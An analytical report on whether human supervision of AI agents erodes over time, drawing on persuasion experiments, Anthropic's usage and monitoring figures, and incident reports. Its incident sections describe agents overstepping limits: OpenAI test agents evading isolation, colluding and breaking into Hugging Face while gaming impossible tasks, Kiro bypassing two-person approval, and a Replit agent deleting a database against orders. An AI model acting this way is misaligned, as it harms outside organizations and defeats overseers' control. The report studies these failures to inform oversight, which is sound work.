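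That speed depended on the fault being obvious. Users could see that the model was flattering them, but a user who misses a subtle error in a program can't report it. OpenAI also still had the previous version and a strong commercial reason to restore it. Restoring it did not undo decisions people had already made on the model's advice, and customers who relied on ChatGPT had to wait for OpenAI to act.

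### When argument improves people's decisions

An AI system that argues well can also help people when it is right. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* tested this with a quiz in which persuaders tried to steer people towards either correct or incorrect answers. According to the abstract, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 was more successful than paid human persuaders at both. A quiz resembles supervision more closely than a political conversation does, because each question has a correct answer.

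The overall effect of such persuasion depends on how often the system is right. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 outputs, of which 95 are right and 5 are wrong. Without explanations, she rejects 10 of the right outputs and accepts 2 of the wrong ones, making 12 mistakes. With persuasive explanations, she rejects only 2 of the right outputs but accepts 4 of the wrong ones, making 6 mistakes. The share of wrong outputs she catches has fallen from 60 to 20 percent. An employer who measured only her total mistakes would conclude that the explanations had helped, and would be right until the system became less accurate or its errors more serious.

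Quiz participants also became less persuaded by the AI as the experiment went on. The researchers suggest that people may have begun to recognize its style, or that the novelty of a fluent and confident partner may have worn off. This small sign of reversion contrasts with the software testers who caught fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions. The testers approved a long series of mostly harmless requests, while the AI in the quiz repeatedly persuaded people, sometimes towards wrong answers. Whether people become more or less sceptical may depend on how often they discover that the system has misled them.

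Other researchers use one AI's arguments to expose another's mistakes. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reported that judging debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. Chandna and colleagues note that the judges in that experiment had several sources of information that the reward models of Wen and colleagues lacked. Argument may therefore help people who can compare it with something else, such as an opposing case or the original text, but mislead people who have only the argument.

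Wen and colleagues discuss several possible aids to evaluators, including debate and AI-written critiques and tests. They caution that most studies of these aids did not evaluate them on subtle, misleading errors. An aid that helps people find ordinary mistakes might be much less helpful for finding errors that have survived training on human approval.

The researchers who studied the consultants recommend similar measures. According to Walsh, they advise employees to verify facts outside the chat and ask for neutral answers, and companies to have separate AI systems criticize the first one's output. Checking outside the chat has the clearest advantage, because the system under review doesn't control what the person sees there. A second AI system may share the first one's blind spots, a risk implied by Ghanem's formula, and neither measure gives a supervisor more time.

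### Whether drift becomes faster or harder to notice

These findings are stronger evidence that drift could become harder to notice than that it will become faster. People in the persuasion experiments barely noticed false claims. The evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues worked as hard as before but missed more errors, although the size of that effect is in doubt. In both cases, the participants would probably have said they were checking properly.

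The case for faster drift is mostly an inference from the economic model, in which people check less once argument has lowered their catch rate. The conversations and evaluations lasted minutes, and the follow-ups months later covered opinions or donations, not supervision. The quiz results are evidence against faster drift, at least over the course of one experiment.

Virginia's judges had years to form a view of a fixed risk score, but an update can change the behaviour of every copy of a model within a day. If the new version is more persuasive but no more accurate, the share of errors that supervisors catch could fall at once in every office that uses it. The fall alone would not be drift, since supervisors might be checking as much as before. Drift would follow if they took finding fewer errors as evidence that the system had improved, and began to check less.

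A company could test for this by giving two groups of supervisors the same agent for several months, showing its explanations to only one group, and comparing how many of the same planted errors each group catches. It would have to repeat the test after each update, because the earlier catch rates might no longer apply.

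## Usage records and fieldwork on AI agents at work

Most experiments on supervision end after one session, but companies that sell AI agents can see what their customers approve, stop and permit over months. Anthropic has published several studies of such records, most of them about its coding agent, Claude Code. In these studies, people gave the agent more freedom within a few months, but it is harder to tell how much control they lost.

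### Automatic approval and interruptions

Claude Code users can switch on automatic approval for a whole session instead of approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience did this in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with 750 did it in over 40 percent.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.

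Taken alone, the rise in automatic approval looks like drift, since people stop giving approvals they used to give one by one. Anthropic thinks people have instead changed how they supervise. A new user who approves every action beforehand rarely needs to interrupt, whereas an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports the same study under a heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate nearly doubled with experience, but experienced users still interrupted only about 9 turns in 100.

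Anthropic's reading holds only if the people who approve automatically are also the ones who interrupt. The two averages can't show this because each covers all sessions. Suppose experienced users approve automatically in 40 of 100 sessions and never interrupt those, but interrupt 15 percent of turns in the other 60. If all sessions have the same number of turns, the overall interruption rate is 9 percent. Nobody would be supervising the 40 automatic sessions, yet the average would make it look as if people had become more watchful.

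Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason, 32 percent were to correct the agent or supply missing technical context. In another 17 percent, users found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and in 7 percent they already had enough help to continue alone. If these shares are the same at every level of experience, corrections rose with experience from about 1.6 to 2.9 per 100 turns. Calculating the share of errors that users caught would require knowing how many turns contained errors.

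The comparison between new and experienced users may also reflect which users stayed. It includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These people probably liked the product from the start, and some of the more cautious users may have left, so automatic approval could become more common with experience even if no individual changed. Anthropic also notes that manual approval was the default, so part of the rise may come from people who always wanted to give the agent more independence but took a while to change the setting.

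From August to December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. An agent that makes fewer mistakes needs fewer corrections, so this decline doesn't show that the staff became less careful.

The length of the agent's turns is just as hard to interpret. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January. This growth continued smoothly between model releases, which suggests that users' trust and ambition grew along with the agent's ability. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, which Anthropic suggests may be due to the many new users or to a return from holiday projects to ordinary work.

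### Permissions that stay in force

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97 percent of the agent's permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had earlier reported 93 percent and blamed "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. If both figures measure the same thing, the rejection rate fell from 7 to 3 percent. But, as with risk scores, users may be rejecting fewer requests because the system has improved.

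Comparing different kinds of request is more informative. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents for approval, so they don't simply accept whatever appears on the screen. In terms of the earlier economic model, a plan is more worth checking than a command because one check covers more work, a user can judge the plan against her own aims, and rejecting it wastes little effort since the agent has not yet built anything. The gap may overstate how selective people are, since someone who asks for a plan first probably intends to examine it, and rejecting one may only mean asking for a revision.

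The low rejection rate for commands would be harmless if nearly all of them were safe, and Anthropic thinks most were. But its experiment with paid testers suggests that users would also approve many unsafe ones.

As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that lets certain kinds of commands run without asking permission, and the share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. About 5 percent of users allowed any command at all. Another 43 percent allowed a general programming tool such as Python, which Anthropic considers equivalent in practice to allowing any command, because a Python program can do almost anything a direct command can.

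These rules are the clearest sign of drift in Anthropic's records. A user who is tired of approving small Python scripts may add a rule that she thinks is a narrow exception but that gives the agent access to nearly everything her account can reach. The rule then stays in force for later tasks, including ones she would have wanted to check. The agent can thus gain more authority than she explicitly decided to give it, even if she has not become complacent.

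The speed at which rules spread is a weaker measure of changing trust. A rule remains until someone deletes it, so the share of users with one can rise even if people write new rules no more often than before. At this pace, every user would also have a rule within about a year, so growth has to slow.

### From human approval to an automated check

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that from 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans would start in "auto mode" by default instead of asking the user for approval. In this mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent can then look for a safer method. If the second model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to asking the user.

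On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans the following week. It planned to change the default for large organizations about a month later, after their administrators had time to review it. Auto mode began in a tool for programmers, and the change would extend it to people who use Claude for other work.

The company justifies the change by arguing that the checker protects users better than their own approvals do. Besides the experiment with paid testers, it examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. In 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode, the agent had taken a seriously harmful action, comparable to deleting rows from a live customer database, that the user had not explicitly asked for.

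These percentages depend on how many sessions the safety system flagged in each mode. If there were 10,000 manual sessions and 10,000 in auto mode, with six serious cases in each group, the two modes would be equally safe. But if the system flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 auto-mode sessions, including all the serious cases, 6 percent of the flagged manual sessions would be serious, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. The comparison is also limited because an AI model graded the harm and because users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in their projects and their caution.

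Anthropic's other tests measured how well the checker resists attack. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wrote synthetic attacks and shared some of them with Anthropic, which used them to improve the checker. The share of all Apollo's attacks that the checker missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, hid malicious instructions in material that the agent would read. None of these attacks succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so the models resisted nearly all of them without the checker. Neither test measured how a person would have done, so neither can show that the checker is a good replacement for one.

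Anthropic was more cautious in the earlier post about what auto mode could replace. In tests, the checker missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user authorized. Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. It has since improved the checker, but in August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

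### Was the new default drift?

Anthropic made this decision openly and gave its reasons, so the company's own decision was not drift. But its main reason was that users had already stopped examining requests, a change nobody had decided on. As in the Dutch student-grants department, a deliberate decision made an existing habit official. Unlike the Dutch law, which a parliament passed, the new default came from a company that earns more when people use its agent for longer tasks. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25 percent more code changes for review, although those who chose it may already have been more productive.

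Whether an individual user decided to delegate depends on what she noticed. Users who had chosen a default kept it unless they accepted a one-time offer to switch. But manual approval was the old default, so a user who carefully read every request had never needed to choose it. Anthropic moved her to auto mode with a notice in the product. She decided to delegate if she read the notice and carried on, but if she dismissed it unread, she lost a power without deciding to give it up, even though someone else had planned the change.

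An employer can prevent this ambiguity by making the decision itself. Garner Health, an Anthropic customer, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. Gusto, another customer, adopted it because tedious requests were leading engineers to bypass the checks entirely. Gusto thus responded to drift by individual engineers with an explicit choice, which restored a check that some of them had abandoned.

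A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions had been starting in a mode that skips all permission requests, and many users had written broad standing rules, which auto mode suspends. When people switch from either arrangement to auto mode, the agent has less freedom than before. As in the Dutch agencies, authority passes to the designers, in this case the people at Anthropic who decide what the checker treats as dangerous. Customers can adjust some of the checker's rules, but most will probably keep the defaults.

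The setting is easy to reverse, since a user can return to manual approval with a keystroke and an administrator can disable auto mode for everyone. Given how the paid testers performed, it is less certain that people who go back to manual approval would read the requests.

### Which decisions people keep

Besides approving an agent's actions, people control a good deal by setting its task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. The paper distinguishes planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished) from execution decisions (such as which files to change and what code to write).

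On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions. They seem to choose the goal themselves and leave most other decisions to the agent. For example, an engineer might decide that customers should be able to download their invoices, but let the agent decide how the program produces the file. This pattern fits the difference between rejected plans and rejected commands.

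The averages cover the whole seven months, so they can't show whether people kept fewer planning decisions in April than in October. The study also leaves out sessions that run without a person taking part, where people may have delegated the most. Anthropic describes these sessions as a substantial share of activity.

Users who knew more about a task let the agent do more between instructions. One instruction from a user rated as an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Experts' sessions also succeeded more often. By the strictest measure, which required evidence such as passing tests, sessions rated intermediate or higher succeeded 28 to 33 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for novice sessions. An expert can specify what she wants, so she needs to direct fewer of the steps. A researcher who measured users' loss of authority by how much the agent did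 alone would wrongly conclude that the most knowledgeable users had lost the most.

That finding has its own weakness, because the same kind of AI model judged both expertise and success from the transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way around. A user might therefore look more expert than she was just because the session went smoothly.

People may also keep the planning decisions only because the agent is still worse at them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but still has large gaps in its judgement about which goals to choose. The user is therefore still better informed about goals. If later models close that gap, Aghion and Tirole's theory predicts that the user will start to accept proposals about goals too, and the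 present division of labour would be a poor guide to what happens then.

### Errors that the finished work conceals

Small choices about method can determine whether a result means anything, so execution matters more than the division of decisions into planning and execution suggests. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh describe fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists test agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed and then average those figures across the group.

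The agent's answer fell within the accepted range, so it would have passed a check of the output. The scientists discovered that it had used a single fly to represent all of them only when they went through its steps. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". Suppose five flies move at 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16 millimetres per second. An agent that reports only the third fly's speed gets the correct average of 10 by luck, while one that reports only the first fly's speed gets 4.

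In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. The researcher's first check was a simple plot of the front legs. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so if the two lines on the plot don't alternate, an earlier step has gone wrong. An expert can check this in a few seconds, which shows that supervision can take little effort if someone knows what to look for. But this check would miss another error that occurred in this work. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame, while the program still runs without an error message and the plot still looks right.

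Neither error would show up in Anthropic's records as an interruption or a rejected request, because nothing on the screen gives a user a reason to object. This is a problem for the company's claim that people need not approve every action as long as they are in a position to intervene when it matters. Passi and Singh argue that timely intervention requires a person to know what the system can and can't do, to see what it is doing, and to have real control over it. Experienced users interrupt the agent more often, which shows that they can stop it but not that they recognize most of the moments when they should.

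Reading the whole record is rarely practical. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents were asked which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer the question. Reading them would take about half an hour, longer than most people would need to look up the answer.

Supervisors can also try to prevent errors by writing more detailed instructions, but the laboratory's scientists disagreed about how detailed they should be. With short instructions, the agent chose the method itself, and it did slightly worse in one small trial. Long instructions supplied so much of the method that the scientists wondered whether the agent was still solving the problem. Giving that much help would be cheating in a test of ability, but in ordinary work it would mean that the user had kept the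 important decisions, though she would also have done much of the work.

The fieldwork can't show whether people check less over time, because the scientists' job was to test agents for faults rather than rely on them. They could also repeat a task and compare the result with a known answer, which someone using an agent for new research can't do. Errors that these scientists nearly missed would probably get past a busier team, but Passi and Singh's cases don't show how common such errors are.

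### AI-led research at Anthropic

Anthropic has also measured how much of its own research its models carry out. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this as information the public needs, alongside figures on the oversight of agents and the use of computing power. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that the company rated its work on a six-step scale developed by the research organization Epoch AI. The scale runs from no AI involvement to AI working with no person in the loop. On the second-highest step, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

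By this measure, Claude led under 1 percent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. AI either led or collaborated with people on more than 90 percent of the work. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously.

The index measures who does the work, not who controls it. A research director whose staff run every experiment can keep full authority over what they study, and a task that Claude leads still has a human supervisor by definition. The rise is evidence of drift only if supervision weakened as Claude took on more of the work, and the index doesn't measure that.

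In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and an automated monitor checked every action before it took effect. Of more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked one in 47,000, or over 21,000. A second system reviewed the agents' transcripts afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 cases a week reached a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the second system flagged one or two transcripts in every 1,000, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People therefore saw at most about one transcript in a million through this channel.

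Anthropic set up this arrangement deliberately, and its engineers presumably also review much of what their own agents produce. But automated systems choose the 50 cases, so errors those systems don't recognize will rarely reach the human reviewers. A constant number of human reviews could also hide a loss of control as the number of agents grows.

The index is also a self-assessment, compiled by Anthropic from internal messages and documents. Business Today reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. A change in how staff write about their work could alter the rating. For example, if they begin to credit Claude in messages where they used to write "I", the measured share might rise even if Claude does no more of the work.

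Outside evaluators have had trouble confirming such figures. In May, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, criticized a survey on model use that Anthropic had cited in an earlier risk report. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. Later in the year, Anthropic gave METR extensive access to private data, but redacted most of what METR found most informative from the published version of its assessment, saying that the information could help competitors. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

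METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Since evaluators with privileged access can disagree with the company about whether models have crossed that threshold, readers should not treat a single percentage as a precise measurement.

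### How far the records reach beyond programming

Anthropic supplies nearly all of these figures, and it has the same commercial interest in them as in its experiment with paid testers. That doesn't make the figures wrong, and some are awkward for the company, such as the number of users who had given its agent almost unlimited permission. But outsiders can't recalculate them or separate the groups that matter, such as people who approve automatically and never interrupt.

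Programmers are also unusual supervisors because they can run a program to see whether it works, compare it with the previous version and restore that version if it fails. Anthropic notes that trust may develop more slowly in law, medicine or finance, where verifying an agent's work can take as much expertise as doing it. The economic model suggests that if checking takes a lot of work, people in those fields may instead either refuse to use an agent or use one and hardly check it.

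The February study offers only a limited view of other occupations, because software accounted for nearly half of the actions taken by agents that customers build with Anthropic's models, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. These agents also had less human involvement in harder work, with some form of it accompanying 87 percent of actions in the simplest tasks and 67 percent in highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so people may be least involved where mistakes are hardest to find. Anthropic adds that the true level of involvement may be lower, because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. On the other hand, the model had no access to reviews that took place later in a customer's own systems.

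Employers' expectations also suggest a slower change than the records of enthusiastic programmers do. In survey results reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a third of organizations expected AI to reduce their workforce in the coming year, while almost half expected little or no change. These expectations don't measure delegation, since a company can keep everyone and still let agents make more decisions. But delegation is easier to reverse when a company still has people who could take the work back. Software companies may lose that ability sooner. The same report finds that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20 percent from 2024. AI may not be the only cause, but fewer people are getting the early experience that would prepare them to supervise agents later.

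### Comparing the pace with older cases

Claude Code users approve nearly every permission request, and Spanish police and Polish clerks accepted nearly every computed result. These rates don't measure how much authority each group gave up, because the decisions can differ in importance. The profile a Polish clerk accepted determined what help a person could get, while a Claude Code request may be for a command that lists the files in a folder. A user can approve hundreds of these requests and still control everything that matters to her.

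The measures of change over time don't match either. The Dutch history follows one department over time, whereas the rise in automatic approval comes from comparing people with different numbers of sessions. The usage records also cover a much shorter period than the studies of American judges. Anthropic's series on approvals, coding sessions and research each cover less than a year, which is too short to show a reversal as slow as the one in Kentucky. The new default makes a longer series harder to obtain, because automatic operation no longer means that the user chose it.

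Only the speed of deliberate decisions can be compared fairly, because that comparison needs only dates. Robodebt went from a minister's signature to full operation in about 19 months. Anthropic tested auto mode for several months, announced the new default on 7 August and began applying it a week later. Anthropic needed no legislation and, because it controls the software, could change the starting mode for all the affected plans at once. But fast changes of this kind are not new, since Kentucky's law changed how judges set bail within months. The agents' records therefore support the prediction that a company can very quickly change who approves an action, but they don't show that people's habits of checking now erode faster than they did around older systems.

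## Incident reports on automation that acts across organizations

A programmer who stops reading an agent's requests gives up authority over her own project. But the agent may also reach systems whose owners never agreed to its use. Incident reports sometimes show what happens to those systems, which approval records don't. They also help test the common argument that the old evidence doesn't apply because older automation stayed inside one organization. The linked Dutch agencies were a partial exception, although they all answered to one government. The programs used by stock traders and petrol stations are clearer exceptions because they reacted to competing firms' programs.

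### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply within minutes and then recovered much of the loss. The main account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010), by the staffs of the American regulators of futures and shares. An investment firm triggered the fall by selling 75,000 E-Minis, futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index. Markets were already nervous about Europe's economy, and Chilton, a commissioner of the futures regulator, stressed in his statement *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was no single culprit.

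WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* recounts that the firm's trader could have sold the contracts in one block, passed the order to a broker or managed the sale personally. The trader instead chose an algorithm that sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

Such a rule relies on high volume meaning that there are plenty of buyers, which was not the case on 6 May. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts, found few other buyers and resold them to one another. Suppose ordinary trading comes to 10,000 contracts a minute, so the algorithm sells 900. If the programs then pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 50,000, the algorithm sells 4,500 in the next minute, even though no one new wants to own any.

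FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in 14 seconds at the worst of the crash, high-frequency firms traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of the total, but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. According to Mother Jones' *What caused flash crash* (2010), the price of the E-Mini fell by more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes. Other firms bought the cheaper futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

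Very little of this was drift. In an earlier sale of similar size, the same trader had combined manual trading with algorithms that considered price and time as well as volume, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. On 6 May, selling the same number took 20 minutes. The trader had handed over more judgement than before, but did so on purpose, and two sales are too few to show a trend. The high-frequency programs seem to have traded much as they had on the previous three days. Nobody had decided that the price should depend on how these programs reacted to one another, but no official or manager lost authority over the market price, because nobody had controlled it before.

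Several parties could have stopped part of the process. The seller could have cancelled its order, but its algorithm kept selling even after the price began to recover. Any trading firm could switch off its own program, and Benzinga's *SEC Report* quotes the regulators as observing that many firms had their own trading pauses. But a firm that pauses also removes a possible buyer, so a sensible precaution by each firm could make matters worse for the others. The exchange could stop everyone at once, and it paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Buyers then returned and the price began to rise.

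The pause worked because all the programs traded in one place under one set of rules. Regulators could also change those rules quickly. On 20 May, two weeks after the crash, the SEC's chair said the agency was working with the exchanges on automatic pauses for individual shares. This supports the continuity position, though it took a highly visible crash to prompt the change.

### Pricing software at German petrol stations

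Automated systems in different firms can also affect one another slowly. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations by mid-2017, and Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied its effects in a 2020 working paper, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They had detailed price records but no list of the stations that used the software, so they looked for sudden shifts in how a station set its prices, such as more frequent changes or faster responses to a rival.

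Stations that adopt the software may differ from those that don't in other ways, such as having profits that were already changing. To reduce this problem, the economists used adoption decisions by brands' headquarters, which are less likely to reflect conditions at a single station. They estimated that adoption raised profit margins by 9 percent, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with exactly two stations, margins didn't change if only one station adopted the software. If both did, margins rose by 28 percent, enough to raise a margin of 8 cents a litre to just over 10.

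The rise began about a year after both stations had adopted the software. This delay suggests that the programs gradually learned that undercutting the rival was unprofitable, rather than starting out with higher prices. Some of the software could learn from data, so the case doesn't fit the strict definition of legacy automation. The software is still older and much narrower than an AI agent.

This case is closer to delegation drift than the other market case. Owners decided to let software set prices, but they may not have decided to stop competing. If they didn't, they delegated more than they intended. However, the economists inferred adoption from prices and could not see how often managers intervened or what they knew. A manager who noticed the higher margins and kept the software for that reason chose that result, even if she never spoke to her competitor.

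Either station could easily, in a technical sense, have withdrawn its software and taken back authority over its prices, but the extra profit gave it little reason to. Drivers had a reason to object but could only buy elsewhere, and might not have known why prices had risen. A competition regulator that looked for an agreement between the stations might have found none.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

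In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The tests ran with reduced safeguards, and the agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

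Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that used an unauthorized message board and about 700 that joined the attack. Most of them came from an internal research model, and about 5 percent from the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, so they looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board came from 198 that none of its models had ever solved. The agents wrongly believed that a correct answer would not count without convincing evidence of how they had obtained it, and the attack did not improve their scores.

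Some agents recognized that the activity was outside their task. One of them held back until another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, which the first agent treated as authorization. No person had authorized the second agent to give that approval. Other agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and contained it on its own systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. By late July, OpenAI had found that its models had also used accounts on four other services, which it acknowledged in an update to its first statement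 (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI could have acted much sooner. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's technical report shows that it missed or failed to act on several warnings. An internal team had noticed messages between agents and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant these signs were. They closed the routes they knew about, and the tests resumed. OpenAI's software for monitoring models' reasoning for signs of misconduct was not running on these tests. The company later calculated that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

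The decisions to reduce the safeguards and to restart the tests were explicit, so neither was drift. As in the Robodebt case, the people who noticed a problem were not the ones who decided whether to continue. OpenAI's account describes poor communication and missing monitors, but it doesn't describe staff gradually ceasing to check test runs, which would have been drift.

OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company wants to eventually make shutdowns for severe problems fully automatic. That would openly give some software more authority in order to limit other software.

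### Drift, disobedience and harm to outsiders

The word "incident" can cover three quite different things:

- **Authority that nobody withdrew.** Someone gives a system a permission for one purpose, and it continues to apply after that purpose has ended.
- **Authority exceeded.** A system does something that its user never allowed or had expressly forbidden.
- **Harm to an organization that delegated nothing.** The people affected had no part in giving the system its task or its permissions.

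Delegation drift occurs when someone hands over authority, nobody withdraws it, and the person loses more of it than they decided to give up. An agent that breaks an explicit rule is different, because it takes authority its user still claimed. Either can harm outsiders, and so can a system that does exactly what its owner wanted.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, the taxonomy of failures mentioned earlier, contains examples of each. In December 2025, Amazon assigned its coding agent Kiro to fix a bug. The agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the usual two-person approval, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. By contrast, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's database despite an explicit order to change nothing. In a third case, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from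 a waiting list and couldn't restore her place.

| Case | Authority that nobody withdrew | Authority exceeded | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 crash | No | No | Investors who sold at very low prices |
| German petrol stations | Possibly, if owners never meant to stop competing | No | Drivers who paid more |
| Hugging Face | Not established | Yes | Hugging Face and other services |
| Amazon's Kiro | Yes, through inherited access | Unclear, since it had the permissions it used | Customers of the cloud service |
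| Replit | No | Yes | None reported |

An incident in Australia shows why a case can't be classified by its outcome alone. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Medicare had not set the agent's task, so Medicare, like Hugging Face, was affected from outside. If the task didn't cover those files, the agent also exceeded its authority. But an investigator could call this drift only after finding an old permission that someone had forgotten to withdraw, or a check that staff had gradually stopped making.

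### Whether older automation harmed outsiders too

The older cases include people harmed by systems they had never agreed to use. A pensioner whose shares sold near the bottom on 6 May had no dealings with the firm selling E-Minis, and German drivers had no say in the petrol stations' software. The claim that older automation stayed inside one organization is therefore false and can't support the novelty position.

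But the harm in these cases came through prices. Each program had permission to make its trades or set its prices, and the damage resulted from how the programs interacted. The agents that attacked Hugging Face entered systems without permission. Computer worms are a closer precedent. In 1988 the Morris worm spread through thousands of machines at universities and other institutions that had no connection with its author. But a worm only follows its author's instructions, while OpenAI's agents worked out for themselves how to break in, during a task that didn't mention Hugging Face.

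The incidents also differ in who could stop the automation, which matters more for reversibility. In 2010, one exchange could halt every program trading the E-Mini. No single operator controlled both Hugging Face's and OpenAI's systems. Hugging Face could remove the agents from its systems but couldn't stop them at their source, while OpenAI could stop its tests but was slower to notice the attack. Each needed information the other held, and OpenAI acknowledged its part five days after Hugging Face's public disclosure. Agents that belong to several companies could be even harder to stop, because switching off one company's agents would leave the others running.

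### What the 695 incidents are

The taxonomy is the largest attempt so far to sort such events by how the interaction between people and agents failed. Its researchers began with two public databases of AI incidents, which together held 3,754 records on 17 June 2026. They selected the 979 records that involved any of 98 agent products, carried an "agentic" label, or had "agent" or "bot" in the title. Removing duplicates left 950.

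They then read the news reports behind each incident and discarded 255 that involved no real agent, no failure, or no failure in dealings with people. The remaining 695 incidents span a decade, and many involve chatbots. A person was involved in each of the system's contributions in 453 incidents, and the system took the lead in the other 242.

The researchers sorted the incidents into 12 types of failure, and an incident could belong to more than one. Three types matter most here:

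| Type of failure | Incidents | Person involved at each step | System took the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overextended authority | 44 (6%) | 16 | 28 |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | 56 (8%) | 43 | 13 |
| Boundary violation | 261 (38%) | 170 | 91 |

Overextended authority is the category closest to delegation drift, but the match is loose. Besides the Kiro case, it includes one in which Microsoft's Copilot kept returning material from more than 20,000 software repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them. The owners lost control of their data, but Copilot didn't start making decisions that the owners used to make. Most of the 16 cases with a person involved at each step were of this kind, so 44 is probably too high a count of delegation drift.

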